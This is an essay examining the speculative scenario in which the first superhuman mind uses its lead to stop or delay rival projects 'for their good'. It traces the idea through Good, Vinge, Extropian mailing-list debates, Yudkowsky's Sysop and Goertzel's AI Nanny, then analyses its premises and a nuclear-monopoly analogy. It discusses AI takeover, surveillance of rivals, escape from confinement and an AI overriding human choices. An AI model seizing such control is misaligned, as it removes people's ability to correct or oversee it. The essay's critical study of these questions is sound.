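# The first superhuman mind that holds back the others: an early singularity scenario and the case against relying on it

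## Where the scenario comes from

In this scenario, the first mind to become far more intelligent than any human uses its lead to stop or delay everyone trying to follow. It does this for their good, and lets them follow once everyone can share the benefits.

The scenario comes from speculation about the technological singularity, the point at which minds smarter than humans exist and begin to drive further change. To transcend is to pass from human-level to far superhuman intelligence, and a transcendee is the person or machine that does so. "The first" means the first transcendee, which could be an AI, an enhanced human or a combination of person and machine. Holding back others means deliberately preventing them from transcending or delaying them. The parts of the scenario came from a statistician's 1965 article, a novelist's 1993 essay and a late-1990s email list.

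### The intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965). David Chalmers's *The Singularity* credits that paper with the basic argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than its makers could, that machine could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth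 century.

The definition alone does not prove that an intelligence explosion would follow. Each round of improvement might be harder than the one before, and the definition does not specify how long a round takes or how many machines are at work. But the argument does give the first such machine a special place, because that machine takes over invention from humans. The hopeful scenario keeps this special place but drops the assumption that the machine is docile. Its first mind takes no orders and is kind by choice.

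### Vinge's essay

At a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, Vernor Vinge quoted Good's passage and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences (*Technological Singularity*, 1993). Vinge said the machine Good described would not be a human tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

Good had written about machines, but Vinge, a science-fiction writer, listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might "wake up". Large computer networks might do so together with their users. The interface between a person and a computer might become so intimate that the user counts as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. The first three depend on better hardware, and because hardware was improving steadily, Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence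 arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

He suspected that the human routes, which he grouped as "intelligence amplification", were much easier than pure AI because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans, though he also feared that these routes would produce a sinister elite. He added that most developers on this path did not recognize it as a route to superhuman intelligence. This would make it harder for the first superhuman mind to hold back the rest, because it would have to watch ordinary work on networks and interfaces as well as the laboratories that announce what they are building.

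Vinge argued by analogy that change would be very fast. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can simulate "what if" questions in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He thought machines that ran such simulations even faster would pull as far ahead of humans as humans are ahead of other animals. He called this event the Singularity because old models of the world would fail at that point. John von Neumann had already used the word, apparently for the acceleration of ordinary progress, but Vinge tied it to superhuman minds.

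Vinge also held that if the singularity can happen, it will. Even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, he argued, progress would continue, because advances in automation bring such large economic, military or even artistic advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He gave no history of bans to support this. His argument is about incentives, and it fits rivals of roughly equal power, any of whom can defect. It doesn't fit a mind far more powerful than all the others. If Vinge was right about governments, only a mind that has already transcended could hold anyone back for long, and the hope is that the first one would do so.

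Vinge also doubted that people could control such a mind once it existed. Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superhuman devices and still use their results safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Given years of their own time, the prisoner would surely find a way out. He argued that building rules into the mind would not help either, because rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than unrestricted versions, and human competition would favour the more dangerous models.

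That left people able to influence the initial conditions, as a small nudge can decide how an avalanche starts. The best outcome Vinge could imagine was for humans to become their own successors, keeping some memory of their roots to temper injustice, and for those who stayed unaltered to be treated benignly. He hoped for benevolence but included no guardian who would decide when the others could follow.

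### The Extropians and the debate of 1998

Much of the early argument over what the first superhuman mind would do took place on the Extropians mailing list. Max More's *The Extropian Principles* (1998) presented Extropianism as a kind of transhumanism that seeks to increase "extropy", his measure of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. Jim McClellan's *The Tomorrow People* (1995), in the British newspaper the Observer, reported that Extropians wanted to be immortal, to travel through space and time, and to privatise the oceans and the air. Libertarians of this kind were unlikely to welcome a guardian with the power to forbid things, which may be one reason why the hope that the first mind would hold back the others appears among them only in fragments.

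In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organized a feature on Vinge's idea for Extropy Online, in which critics wrote short comments and Vinge answered them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose comment was limited to 1,500 words, covered the same questions at greater length in *Singularity Analysis*, where he called the feature the "Singularity Colloquium". From the feature, the argument moved to the mailing list, and *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) preserves some of the September posts.

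Vinge's contribution there distinguished three cases for planning purposes, a classification that later writers kept. The cases are no singularity, or none that anyone could recognize; a hard takeoff, in which intelligence rises from human-level to far superhuman within hours to months; and a soft takeoff, in which that rise takes years to decades. In a hard takeoff, the first superhuman mind may have no close competitors by the time anyone else notices it. It would have them throughout a soft takeoff, and it is hard to see how it could hold them back without their consent.

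Vinge also ranked the possible outcomes by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet on them. He thought a very hard takeoff from "fine-grained" distributed systems was most likely. His second choice was no singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", in which humans and their machines become superhuman as a whole society, probably very gently. Even the outcome he thought most likely doesn't fit well with a single guardian, since intelligence that arises across many small devices need not form one mind with one policy.

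Hanson asked why anyone should expect such rapid progress. He argued that if progress depends on processor speed, two facts are hard to explain. Rates of progress rose greatly over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, though the human brain got no faster. Computers then became enormously faster during the twentieth century, but progress hardly sped up. Hal Finney replied that computers might still be too small a share of the combined power of computers and human brains to have a noticeable effect, and that they would overtake human brainpower within a few decades. Hanson granted this for the sake of argument and estimated that the economy would then double perhaps every two years. That would be extremely fast by historical standards, but two years is a long time for a leader to hold back every rival.

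Finney also described "social shear", in which some people push forward as fast as they can, others hang back, and still others try to hold society together. Hanson answered that economies have long had more ideas than they could absorb. He eventually gave up on the exercise, concluding that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes will come when superhumans do, and was not willing to defend his dramatic opinions about timing and speed. This was a fair complaint. Many participants in the debate took the possibility of a hard takeoff seriously, but nobody had shown that it was likely.

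### One mind before all the others

Dan Clemmensen (1998) had already posted a blunt version of the single-winner scenario to the list. In *Re: Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans*, he wrote on 6 May that the first superintelligence would very likely begin as an augmented human, one person in collaboration with a computer. Because this combined being could rapidly enlarge its computer half, he saw no reason to assume that a second superintelligence would appear before the first had taken over the world. He thought an AI with no human component would be harder to achieve than a collaboration, and he gave it a probability near zero.

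He compared the internet's raw computing power to a supercooled liquid, which stays liquid below its freezing point until a seed crystal drops in and the whole mass turns solid. The crystal was software that nobody had yet written. He expected the change to be practically instantaneous because the hardware would already be in place.

Clemmensen assumed a "single human" for the size of the initiator, "instantaneous" for the rate of change and "single entity" for the population afterwards, and he admitted that he had spent little time on the alternatives. He now thought that a small group in a laboratory, or even an internet mailing list, might initiate the change. These assumptions depend on each other. If the change were not nearly instant, a rival team would have time to finish its own superintelligence, and there would be much less reason to expect a single entity to take over.

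Clemmensen was replying to Paul Hughes (1998), who had asked whether he expected only one ego to survive, with uploaded humans (copies of human minds that run on computers) as cells in its brain if they were lucky. Clemmensen said that was his opinion. He thought the new mind might permit uploading or compel it, and might or might not allow humans to go on existing in any form. He considered its decisions beyond human analysis. Clemmensen thus contributed the idea of a sole winner strong enough to stop all rivals, but gave no reason to think it would be kind.

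A quarrel over this broke out in August. Den Otter, a list member who thought that transhumanists should organize to save themselves, argued in *Re: 5,000,000,000 transhumans?* (1998) that a superintelligence needs nobody and that any head start could be decisive. He gave a chance of 50% or more that superintelligence would go to a small group or a single entity, and a chance of about a third that a superintelligence would want to help humans upgrade, but he offered no basis for either number.

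More (1998), in a post of the same title, had promised the opposite: he expected to be among the first superintelligences, and "I intend to uplift others". He thought superintelligences would still gain from a division of labour and that more of them would mean more points of view. He made this promise because he rejected the idea of a sudden leap that would leave one mind alone at the top. Philip Witham (1998), in *Re: Singularity or Holocaust?*, had argued for a similar result from self-interest. He reasoned that the billions of people who buy cheap improvements would stay richer in total than any individual, so a mind that helped the rest of the world improve would grow faster.

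Other members disputed the head start that den Otter assumed. Peter McCluskey (1998), in *Re: 5,000,000,000 transhumans?*, predicted that the first superintelligence would think more slowly than the best humans. He asked why its builders would wait for very fast hardware if they knew how to do the job earlier. A few days later, McCluskey (1998), in *Re: 5,000,000 transhumans*, objected that den Otter was treating a single sudden leap as if it needed no justification. Anders Sandberg (1998), in *Re: Singularity or Holocaust?*, had already asked what sort of technology would let one player dominate before the rest could react. The hope requires a lone winner that is also generous, but most people on this list who expected one did not expect the other.

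### Leaving the decision to superintelligence

In December 1998 Yudkowsky and Hughes argued about a more basic question, whether humans should want a say at all. Yudkowsky distrusted the goals that evolution had built into people. He wrote that putting one's own survival first merely meant embracing "a set of genetic puppet strings".

Hughes (1998) replied on 3 December that if human goals are arbitrary because evolution produced them, then so is any "pure logic" that a human brain comes up with. He was most certain of his own awareness, and he would rather preserve it than lose it to an "arguably greater intelligence". He used "arguably" deliberately, since speed and complexity do not necessarily make a mind wiser.

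Yudkowsky stood by his position. On 6 December, Hughes (1998) quoted him in *Re: Singularity of another kind* as willing "to default to the opinions of superintelligence", a decision he would not change even if he knew that it would end in human death. He was not proposing to exterminate anyone, and he would have been content for people to grow slowly into "Powers", the list's word for vastly superhuman minds. But he thought humans had a dismal record of deciding when ends justify means, so he wanted superintelligence to make such decisions. He was 98% confident that the singularity was good and only 40% confident that human awareness was.

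Hughes answered with a wager. Keeping his awareness and surrendering it might both have an infinite payoff, so he would take the path that started from what he was surer of. This is the weaker of his two arguments, because Yudkowsky had already pointed out that being certain of something is different from wanting it. Yudkowsky was more certain that the Second World War had happened than that superintelligence was possible, but he obviously preferred superintelligence. The doubt about "arguably greater" is harder to dismiss, because deferring to another mind makes sense only if that mind judges better.

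The philosopher Nick Bostrom pressed this doubt in a parallel exchange. He observed that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and that a mind might recognize what is good without being motivated to act on it. He wanted designers to build in strong moral drives, with a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this exactly the wrong answer. If the designers defined "human" too rigidly, he argued, people might live for unimaginably long under a protector that forbade them to upload or even to relieve their own boredom. He allowed a 1% chance that built-in "coercions" could lead to paradise where the alternative was extermination, but noted that the scheme would also require either banning human intelligence enhancement or imposing the same coercions on humans.

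Yudkowsky later changed his mind about deference. Still, the nightmare he described in 1998 is the same as the hopeful scenario, except that the well-meaning guardian holding everyone back never lets them through.

### Pieces of the hope

No author has been traced for the word "transcendee" or for the hope in its complete form. The hope did not obviously fit the list's own classification of opinion. In a message that Sandberg (1999) quoted that January in *Re: Singularity: Just Say No!*, Chris Wolcomb sorted people into four camps by whether they thought the singularity inevitable and whether they wanted it soon, late or never. Sandberg protested that he belonged to none of them, and neither would someone who wants the singularity soon for one benevolent mind and later for everybody else.

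Fiction came closer to this hope. The novelist David Brin, who commented on Vinge in 1998, was then writing a sequel to Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. He found in Asimov an implicit image of conservative robots who fear human transcendence and might work for thousands of years to prevent a human singularity, because they believe it would harm us. These robots hold humanity back out of concern, as the hope requires. Brin did not offer them as a model or say when they would let humans through.

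Den Otter proposed a related but selfish idea. Den Otter (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, argued that a rational person will do almost anything to delay the singularity until he himself can transcend. Since nobody could manage that alone, he wanted a group whose members would transcend together. Den Otter (1998), in *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, had sketched the procedure a few months earlier. Everyone would watch everyone else closely, and when the technology was ready they would all upload and augment themselves at the same moment. Den Otter (1999), in *Re: Posthumans in Nature*, called this "synchronized ascension". The plan includes the delay and simultaneous sharing of the hoped-for scenario, but only for members of the project, and ordinary humans do the waiting before anyone has transcended.

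Yudkowsky (1999) argued in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* that den Otter's premises give everyone a reason to sabotage everyone else. If any Power other than oneself is an unacceptable threat, then only one person can ever become a Power. He put any individual's chance of winning at no more than one in a hundred. He thought it was better to build an AI as fast as possible and bet that it would befriend humans and upgrade them gently.

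A year later, in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) described what such an AI might do. His description seems to be the closest anyone on the list came to stating the hope. The "Sysop Mind", named after the system operator who administers a shared computer, would be an artificial mind that carries out a set of initial instructions for lack of anything better to do. One instruction would be to offer den Otter, like anyone else, the chance to upload and upgrade. Another would be to stop the upgraded den Otter from harming others. The Sysop would therefore have to stay more intelligent than he was. It would also have to keep stronger physical defences than his or, more probably, let him act on the outside world only through an interface it controlled. Yudkowsky doubted that this would feel constricting, because a person could reach any goal that did not conflict with the Sysop's own as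 easily as if they were the Sysop.

In the hopeful scenario, the first mind delays the others and then shares. The Sysop shares at once but keeps a permanent lead, so the others may transcend without ever being allowed to catch up. Both scenarios depend on the leader's goals staying the same, and Yudkowsky conceded "a significant probability" that something would override them. In the thread that followed, *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, den Otter apparently objected that the Sysop could change its mind at any time, for any reason. The reply was that "if it doesn't happen in the first few hours, you're safe forever." Den Otter asked whether those were objective hours, because a fast enough mind could fit an enormous amount of subjective time into them.

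## What the hope assumes, premise by premise

Den Otter's doubt about the Sysop, that it might change its mind, concerns only one of the things that would have to go right. As an argument, the hope has six premises:

1. One mind gets clearly ahead of all the others.
2. It can detect its rivals and stop them.
3. It can afford to wait, and so can the people who produce it. Taking time does not cost them the lead.
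4. It cares about everyone, and it still does after it has changed itself.
5. It knows what would benefit everyone, and it may rightly impose that on them.
6. It ends the restriction when the time comes.

If all six are true, the first holds the others back for their own good and later lets them through.

### What goes wrong without each premise

The hope assumes that one mind gets clearly ahead. Otherwise, several minds of similar strength would have to bargain, and a kind one could not hold the others back. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, described how a clear lead might arise if uploads come before human-level AI. Someone enhances one upload by running it faster, giving it more computing resources or streamlining its design. Past some point, an intelligence explosion begins, and if the takeoff is hard, that upload becomes superhuman while everybody else stays roughly human.

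A lead in intelligence doesn't stop anyone by itself. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, distinguish local solutions, which make one AI safe, from global solutions, which cover every AI on Earth. A benevolent first superhuman mind is only a local solution until it can find and stop every other project. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel described some of what that would take in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), which proposes a guardian with access to worldwide surveillance, both online and physical, and control of a massive force of robots. He compared the way it would notice someone building a smarter machine to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. But that person knows where the chimps are, and rival projects could be anywhere. If the first mind can stop only some of them, it delays only those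 who comply, and the next to become superhuman will be whoever hides best.

Waiting is risky for anyone with close competitors. Chalmers had suggested that people might choose to slow AI development to reduce its risks. Shulman (2011) objected that a lead in AI might bring overwhelming military advantage, which could set off an arms race between states. A front-runner under this pressure may launch the first superhuman mind before anyone has properly checked its goals, or a less careful rival may overtake it. The first mind would have a similar problem if others were close behind. It couldn't spend decades deciding when they were ready, and might have to act against them early and roughly.

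A first superhuman mind with enough power and time could hold the others back just as firmly if it did not care about anyone else. Bostrom wrote that if his upload were bent on preventing others from uploading, it might succeed, and the world would then reflect the preferences of one egoist. Vice's *What if one country achieves the singularity first* treats this as the normal case, in which the first person or group does whatever is necessary to limit everyone else's gains and so protect its own power indefinitely. That is a guess about motives, and the first might have others. But the people held back would find it hard to tell whether the first mind cared about them, since it would begin by stopping them either way.

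The first superhuman mind must also keep caring after it has rebuilt itself. Goertzel's critics asked why his Nanny wouldn't adopt the goal of becoming a dictator. He replied that nothing would push it to become selfish, and that "power corrupts" is a statement about human psychology, not a law of intelligent systems. This reply depends partly on his design, which strongly inhibits the Nanny from changing its goals or rapidly changing its intelligence. In the hopeful scenario, the first mind has already changed its intelligence enormously, and if it began as a human, it started with human psychology.

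Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) objects more broadly that minds and political communities are never fully unified. It says they come together for narrow tasks against outside resistance and quickly become incoherent again once the resistance is gone. If so, a first superhuman mind that had beaten every rival would have lost one of the things that kept its purpose stable. The evidence comes from existing minds and societies. An engineered mind might differ, but the hope depends on its purpose staying stable without rivals.

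A mind with good intentions could still be wrong about what is good for people. Suppose it decides that everyone should wait eighty years. Bostrom considered the view that a desirable future should include as many as possible of the people now alive, though he left open whether it is correct. On that view, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because almost everyone now alive would miss it unless there were a breakthrough in life extension or widespread preservation of the dead by freezing. Goertzel's Nanny could rule for up to 200 years, but its mandate would include helping to abolish involuntary death, so people might survive the wait.

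Even if the first mind judged the benefits correctly, it would need a right to impose them, and without that right it would be a well-meaning tyrant. Goertzel partly addressed this by giving his Nanny a strong inhibition against any action that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. This protects large majorities, but not someone who wants to transcend now against their neighbours' wishes.

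Finally, the hope assumes that the restriction will end. *The perpetual technological cage* predicts that the first countries with superintelligence would permanently prevent all others from building it, by force if necessary, much as the first nuclear powers used treaties to discourage the spread of nuclear weapons. Unlike those treaties, which limited weapons, a monopoly on superintelligence would limit the means of invention. The prediction is about states, which have their own interests to protect, whereas the hope assumes a first mind without such interests. But even a benevolent first mind could keep finding reasons to wait another year. The result would be lock-in, a state of the world that those who live in it can no longer change.

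### Multiplying the premises

The hope comes true only if all six premises are true together. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of this is the product of each premise's chance given the ones before it:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1 to 3) × P(5 | 1 to 4) × P(6 | 1 to 5)

Here P(2 | 1) is the chance that the first superhuman mind can detect and stop its rivals, given that it has got clearly ahead. If all six terms are 0.9, the product is about 0.53, and if they are all 0.8, it is about 0.26. For the hope to have even odds, each term would have to be about 0.89. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of the terms.

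Multiplying the probabilities of the premises can give the wrong answer if each is estimated without assuming that the earlier ones hold. Suppose a clear lead has a chance of 0.5, and the ability to stop rivals, considered on its own, also has a chance of 0.5. Multiplying these gives 0.25. But a mind that is clearly ahead is much better placed to stop its rivals than a typical competitor is. If its chance of doing so is 0.9, the two premises together have a chance of 0.45. A hard takeoff would make several of the premises more likely, so people who expect one can reasonably give the hope a higher probability than people who don't. It would do much less to raise the probability of the premises about the first mind's character and judgement.

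The product also doesn't distinguish harmless failures from terrible ones. If no mind gets ahead, the hope fails, but people can still try something else. If a mind gets ahead, stops its rivals and can safely wait, but turns out to be uncaring, mistaken or unwilling to give up power, people may have no way to correct it. If every term is 0.8, the chance that a mind has that power and time is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Subtracting the 0.26 for complete success leaves about 0.25 for a guardian that fails in at least one of these ways, which makes such a failure almost as likely as complete success. If every term is 0.9, the chance of such a failure is about 0.20 and the chance of complete success is about 0.53.

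Even so, a low product does not settle whether to rely on the hope, because that also depends on the alternatives. A 0.26 chance would be excellent if every alternative had a 0.05 chance, and poor if one of them had a 0.5 chance. The alternatives have premises too, and things could also turn out well in some way the six premises don't describe.

### Four related ideas

People discuss several neighbouring ideas in similar language, and evidence for one of them is not always evidence for the hope.

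The broadest concept is the singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. His examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine and an upload that has taken over the world. A moral code could also qualify if enough people followed it, favoured others who followed it and could detect those who did not. By the same reasoning, so could a treaty with strong enough enforcement. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth.

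The first superhuman mind would therefore be a singleton for as long as it held everyone back, but most of the singletons on Bostrom's list are nothing like a benevolent first mind. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, but someone could agree with him and still give the hope almost no chance. He also thought a singleton might be permanently stable if surveillance and mind-control technologies let it prevent internal challenges, whereas the hope requires the first mind to give up its control over who may transcend.

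*Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism site EA Forum, defines the term as a position of superiority sufficient for complete world domination. The advantage depends on the opposition, so a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, because the holder may have to be safe from existing and future attacks. The definition doesn't cover what the holder wants, so the first superhuman mind could gain this advantage and use it to free everyone, use it to enslave everyone or do nothing with it.

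In debates about AI, a "pivotal act" commonly means one intervention that ends the danger from rival projects. LessWrong, a discussion site long concerned with AI risk, defines it more widely as any action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, and warns against stretching the term. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* says that most people picked up the term from context and never read the definition. In either sense, a pivotal act is an event, while the first transcendee in the hopeful scenario has to keep up a policy for years and then reverse it. People might also perform a pivotal act with a limited AI and never produce a transcendee. Andrew Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, objects to getting the whole change from a single agent, partly because of the side effects of being an institution willing to act that way.

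Goertzel's AI Nanny comes closest to the hope, because its purpose is to delay the singularity while people work out how to have a good one. Goertzel had already written about "singularity stewardship" in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004). A benevolent first needs no instructions because it decides for itself what to do and when to stop, but people choose the Nanny's goals before they switch it on. Those goals include handing control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel admitted was somewhat arbitrary. The Nanny should also be open to suggestions from thoughtful humans that it has misunderstood its goals, although he conceded that it might misunderstand this instruction too.

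The Nanny is supposed to be only mildly superhuman, but Goertzel put it perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. Many people would say that such a mind had already transcended. His later journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a version that forestalls the singularity forever, which is the outcome the hope is supposed to avoid. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a fully friendly AI. Goertzel found this kind of objection implausible, since keeping goals intact through radical self-improvement seemed to him much harder than building a mind that doesn't radically improve itself. On his view, the Nanny has an advantage over a benevolent first mind, which has to solve the harder problem.

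### Two cases at the edge

The first mind to transcend might ignore everyone else. It may have all the power the hope requires, but it falls outside the scenario because it holds nobody back. The second mind to transcend could then become the guardian or the tyrant. The case is less clear if the first mind ignores people but uses up the energy or computers they need in order to follow. It stops them from transcending, but only as a side effect. The scenario requires it to hold them back deliberately, so it doesn't count either, even though the people left behind are no better off than if it had done so.

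Suppose the first superhuman mind uplifts everyone at once and delays nobody, much as More promised to do if he got there early. This mind is also benevolent, but it needs fewer of the six premises, because it doesn't have to find and stop rivals or end a restriction. It does need one premise of its own, that billions of people can transcend together without disaster. The hope for a mind that holds others back makes sense only if that premise is false, or at least too risky to act on. Anyone who defends the delay therefore has to explain what would go wrong if the first mind shared immediately, and why waiting would fix it.

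The hope's last premise is that the guardian will eventually let others follow it. Goertzel wanted multiple copies of himself, some staying much as he was and others gradually merging with far more powerful minds, and he wanted the same choice for everyone else. A guardian that abolished disease and poverty and announced that everyone now shared the benefits, but never allowed anyone to transcend, would not satisfy this premise.

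### The case for a benevolent first

The best argument for the hope is that uncontrolled competition may be worse. Bostrom listed problems that a world of many independent powers might be unable to solve, including arms races with new weapons, a wasteful race to colonize space and extreme inequality after one group gains a decisive technology. He also argued, in *The Future of Human Evolution*, that people could control their own evolution only if there were a singleton.

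The danger is greatest if attack is easier than defence. Bostrom thought that a destructive self-replicating nanobot would be considerably easier to make than a defence against it, and that regulators would struggle to find the makers because the work needs no rare isotopes or large factories. Two roughly equal rivals with such technology might each have reason to build up weapons and strike first. Goertzel added that as technology advances, people need less money, education and intelligence to do great damage. *Would concentration of power be bad given offense dominant* argues that mutual deterrence is the only real check on weapons that favour the attacker, and that it is likely to break down. The paper concludes that there is no reasonable alternative to letting one coalition control the technology, even though the rest of humanity would be subject to its whims.

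The same kind of arithmetic can also count against competition. Suppose that twenty developers each have a 0.95 chance of producing a superhuman mind that causes no catastrophe, that their chances are independent, and that one catastrophe would ruin everything. The chance that all twenty succeed is about 0.36. That is lower than the hope's 0.53 with every premise at 0.9, but higher than its 0.26 with every premise at 0.8. These figures are also invented, and they don't compare how bad the failures would be. Still, a reasonable person might for this reason prefer one careful actor with enough power to end the danger for everyone over a world where every developer has to be careful.

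Turchin and colleagues cite the history of nuclear weapons as some support for the idea that the leader would be careful. The scientists of the Manhattan Project worried about the global risks of the first nuclear explosion and wrote a report on whether it could start a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Later programmes were less careful, by the paper's account. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb over its own troops, and Indian workers dropped explosives intended for their country's first device during assembly. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a first concerted effort on AI might likewise attract better minds and plan more safely than its successors. This is a small sample of accidents during development, and the Manhattan Project scientists' care about the atmosphere is weak evidence of how the winner of a race would treat everyone else afterwards.

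The central condition is that the leading group knows how to align AIs, so that they pursue what their makers intend. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races* says that if some group worked this out, "we would want those people to win a race", but that nobody knows how to do it yet. Without that knowledge, people who mean to support a careful leader can end up supporting whoever claims to be careful. Turchin and colleagues also warn that the idea of using the first AI to take over the world gives people a motive to militarize AI.

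The argument from competition also supports more than one kind of singleton. If the problem is that many independent powers can't coordinate, a democratic world republic might solve it as well as a benevolent transcendee could. Bostrom noted that a group with a decisive technology might form a singleton by taking enormous resources for itself, while people who created one beforehand might have shared the benefits more fairly.

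## Whether one mind could get far enough ahead to stop the rest

A benevolent first mind could end dangerous competition only if it were able to stop the competitors. Anders Sandberg asked what this would take in his comment on Vinge for the 1998 Extropy Online feature. People in that debate often imagined a "dominant technology", one that gives its first owner practically unlimited power over everybody else. Their candidates included superintelligent AI, nanotechnology and nuclear weapons. Sandberg thought a technology would have to meet four conditions to become dominant:

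1. No other technology can stop it, and neither can simple measures such as hiding and infiltration.
2. Its owner is far enough ahead to prevent anyone from developing a similar or competing technology.
3. The owner can detect attempts to develop one.
4. The owner is clearly willing to use it to dominate, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally.

The hope's first two premises, a clear lead and the ability to find and stop rivals, correspond to the first three conditions. The fourth is difficult for a benevolent mind because the people who might strike back are among those it means to help, and it may fail to stop them if it refuses to hurt them.

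Sandberg doubted that superintelligence or nanotechnology would meet the conditions. He expected plenty of earlier research, competing groups and early prototypes, so no owner would start far ahead. He cited nuclear weapons, which the United States had first but whose development it could not control worldwide.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. Americans disagreed widely about how long the monopoly would last. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, predicted that the Soviets would need twenty years, and President Truman thought they would never match the American achievement.

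The CIA's analysts came closer, but their estimates got worse over time, as *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) recounts. In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 most probable, and in a memorandum that month, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, they considered even mid-1950 only "remotely possible". They also reported that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in 1947. They repeated their dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

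The analysts had evidence that should have worried them. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, when the entire United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium this pure can be used to separate uranium metal from its ore, and Steury writes that such a quantity could have had no other purpose. It was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But the analysts trusted prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviets had far less ore than that, and concluded that the Soviet programme must be going badly. In fact, the Soviets had been mining usable uranium in the Urals since at least 1946.

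The United States was also building a network to detect atomic explosions. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that an interim network was running routinely by the spring of 1949, though a fuller system was not yet in place. But anyone who wants to stop a rival has to find the project before it is finished, and an explosion shows that the rival has already succeeded.

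Americans did try to prevent a Soviet bomb without fighting. The United States had a near-monopoly on high-grade uranium ore, which is at least 50% uranium, and a joint British and American trust quickly took control of sources abroad. This left the Soviets with ore that often contained only 1 or 2% uranium. Western governments also restricted exports of equipment that might help produce uranium. The shortage was a handicap, but the Soviets worked around it, and the policy made the analysts overconfident. Washington also tried diplomacy with the Baruch Plan of June 1946. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the plan along with other proposals for international control.

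Some American officers wanted to attack first. Gentile's *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000) describes a classified memorandum of April 1948 in which Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons. In December 1947, the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini had already argued that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence, and that the country should be ready to use them before an enemy could do significant damage.

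The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the board's report to Truman with these passages marked, and acknowledged that such a change was a political decision for him. One proposal would have made it the president's duty, after consulting the Cabinet, to order an atomic strike to forestall an atomic attack. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Preventive war never became official policy, partly because it went against the ideal that America should not strike first, and partly because nobody had settled what would justify it. Two of the boldest public calls for it came in 1950, after the monopoly had ended, and General Orvil Anderson lost his post over one of them.

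A preventive war might not have worked anyway. At the end of June 1947 the American stockpile held only 13 warheads. In May 1949 a committee of six officers assessed a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*). The committee assumed that every bomb would reach its target, but still expected Soviet industrial capacity to fall by only 30 to 40%, and not permanently, with up to 2.7 million people killed. It concluded that the attack would not force a surrender or critically weaken the leadership's hold on the people, most of whom would become more united and more willing to fight. It also concluded that Soviet forces could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed, although they regarded the psychological conclusions as informed opinion and expected certain industries,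 such as oil, to suffer much more than the average.

The Soviets also had help that a uranium embargo couldn't take away. They had spies, German scientists and information the Americans had published, and they knew for certain that a bomb was possible. The analysts had based their timetable on the American project, but a follower doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's experiments, and the leader's success shows that the goal can be reached.

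The monopoly fell far short of Sandberg's conditions. The United States could not reliably detect the rival project, could not prevent it without going to war, and was unwilling to do so. Even a war would probably not have been enough. The four-year lead was long by most standards, but it ended sooner than the United States thought possible.

### Where the comparison with superintelligence fails

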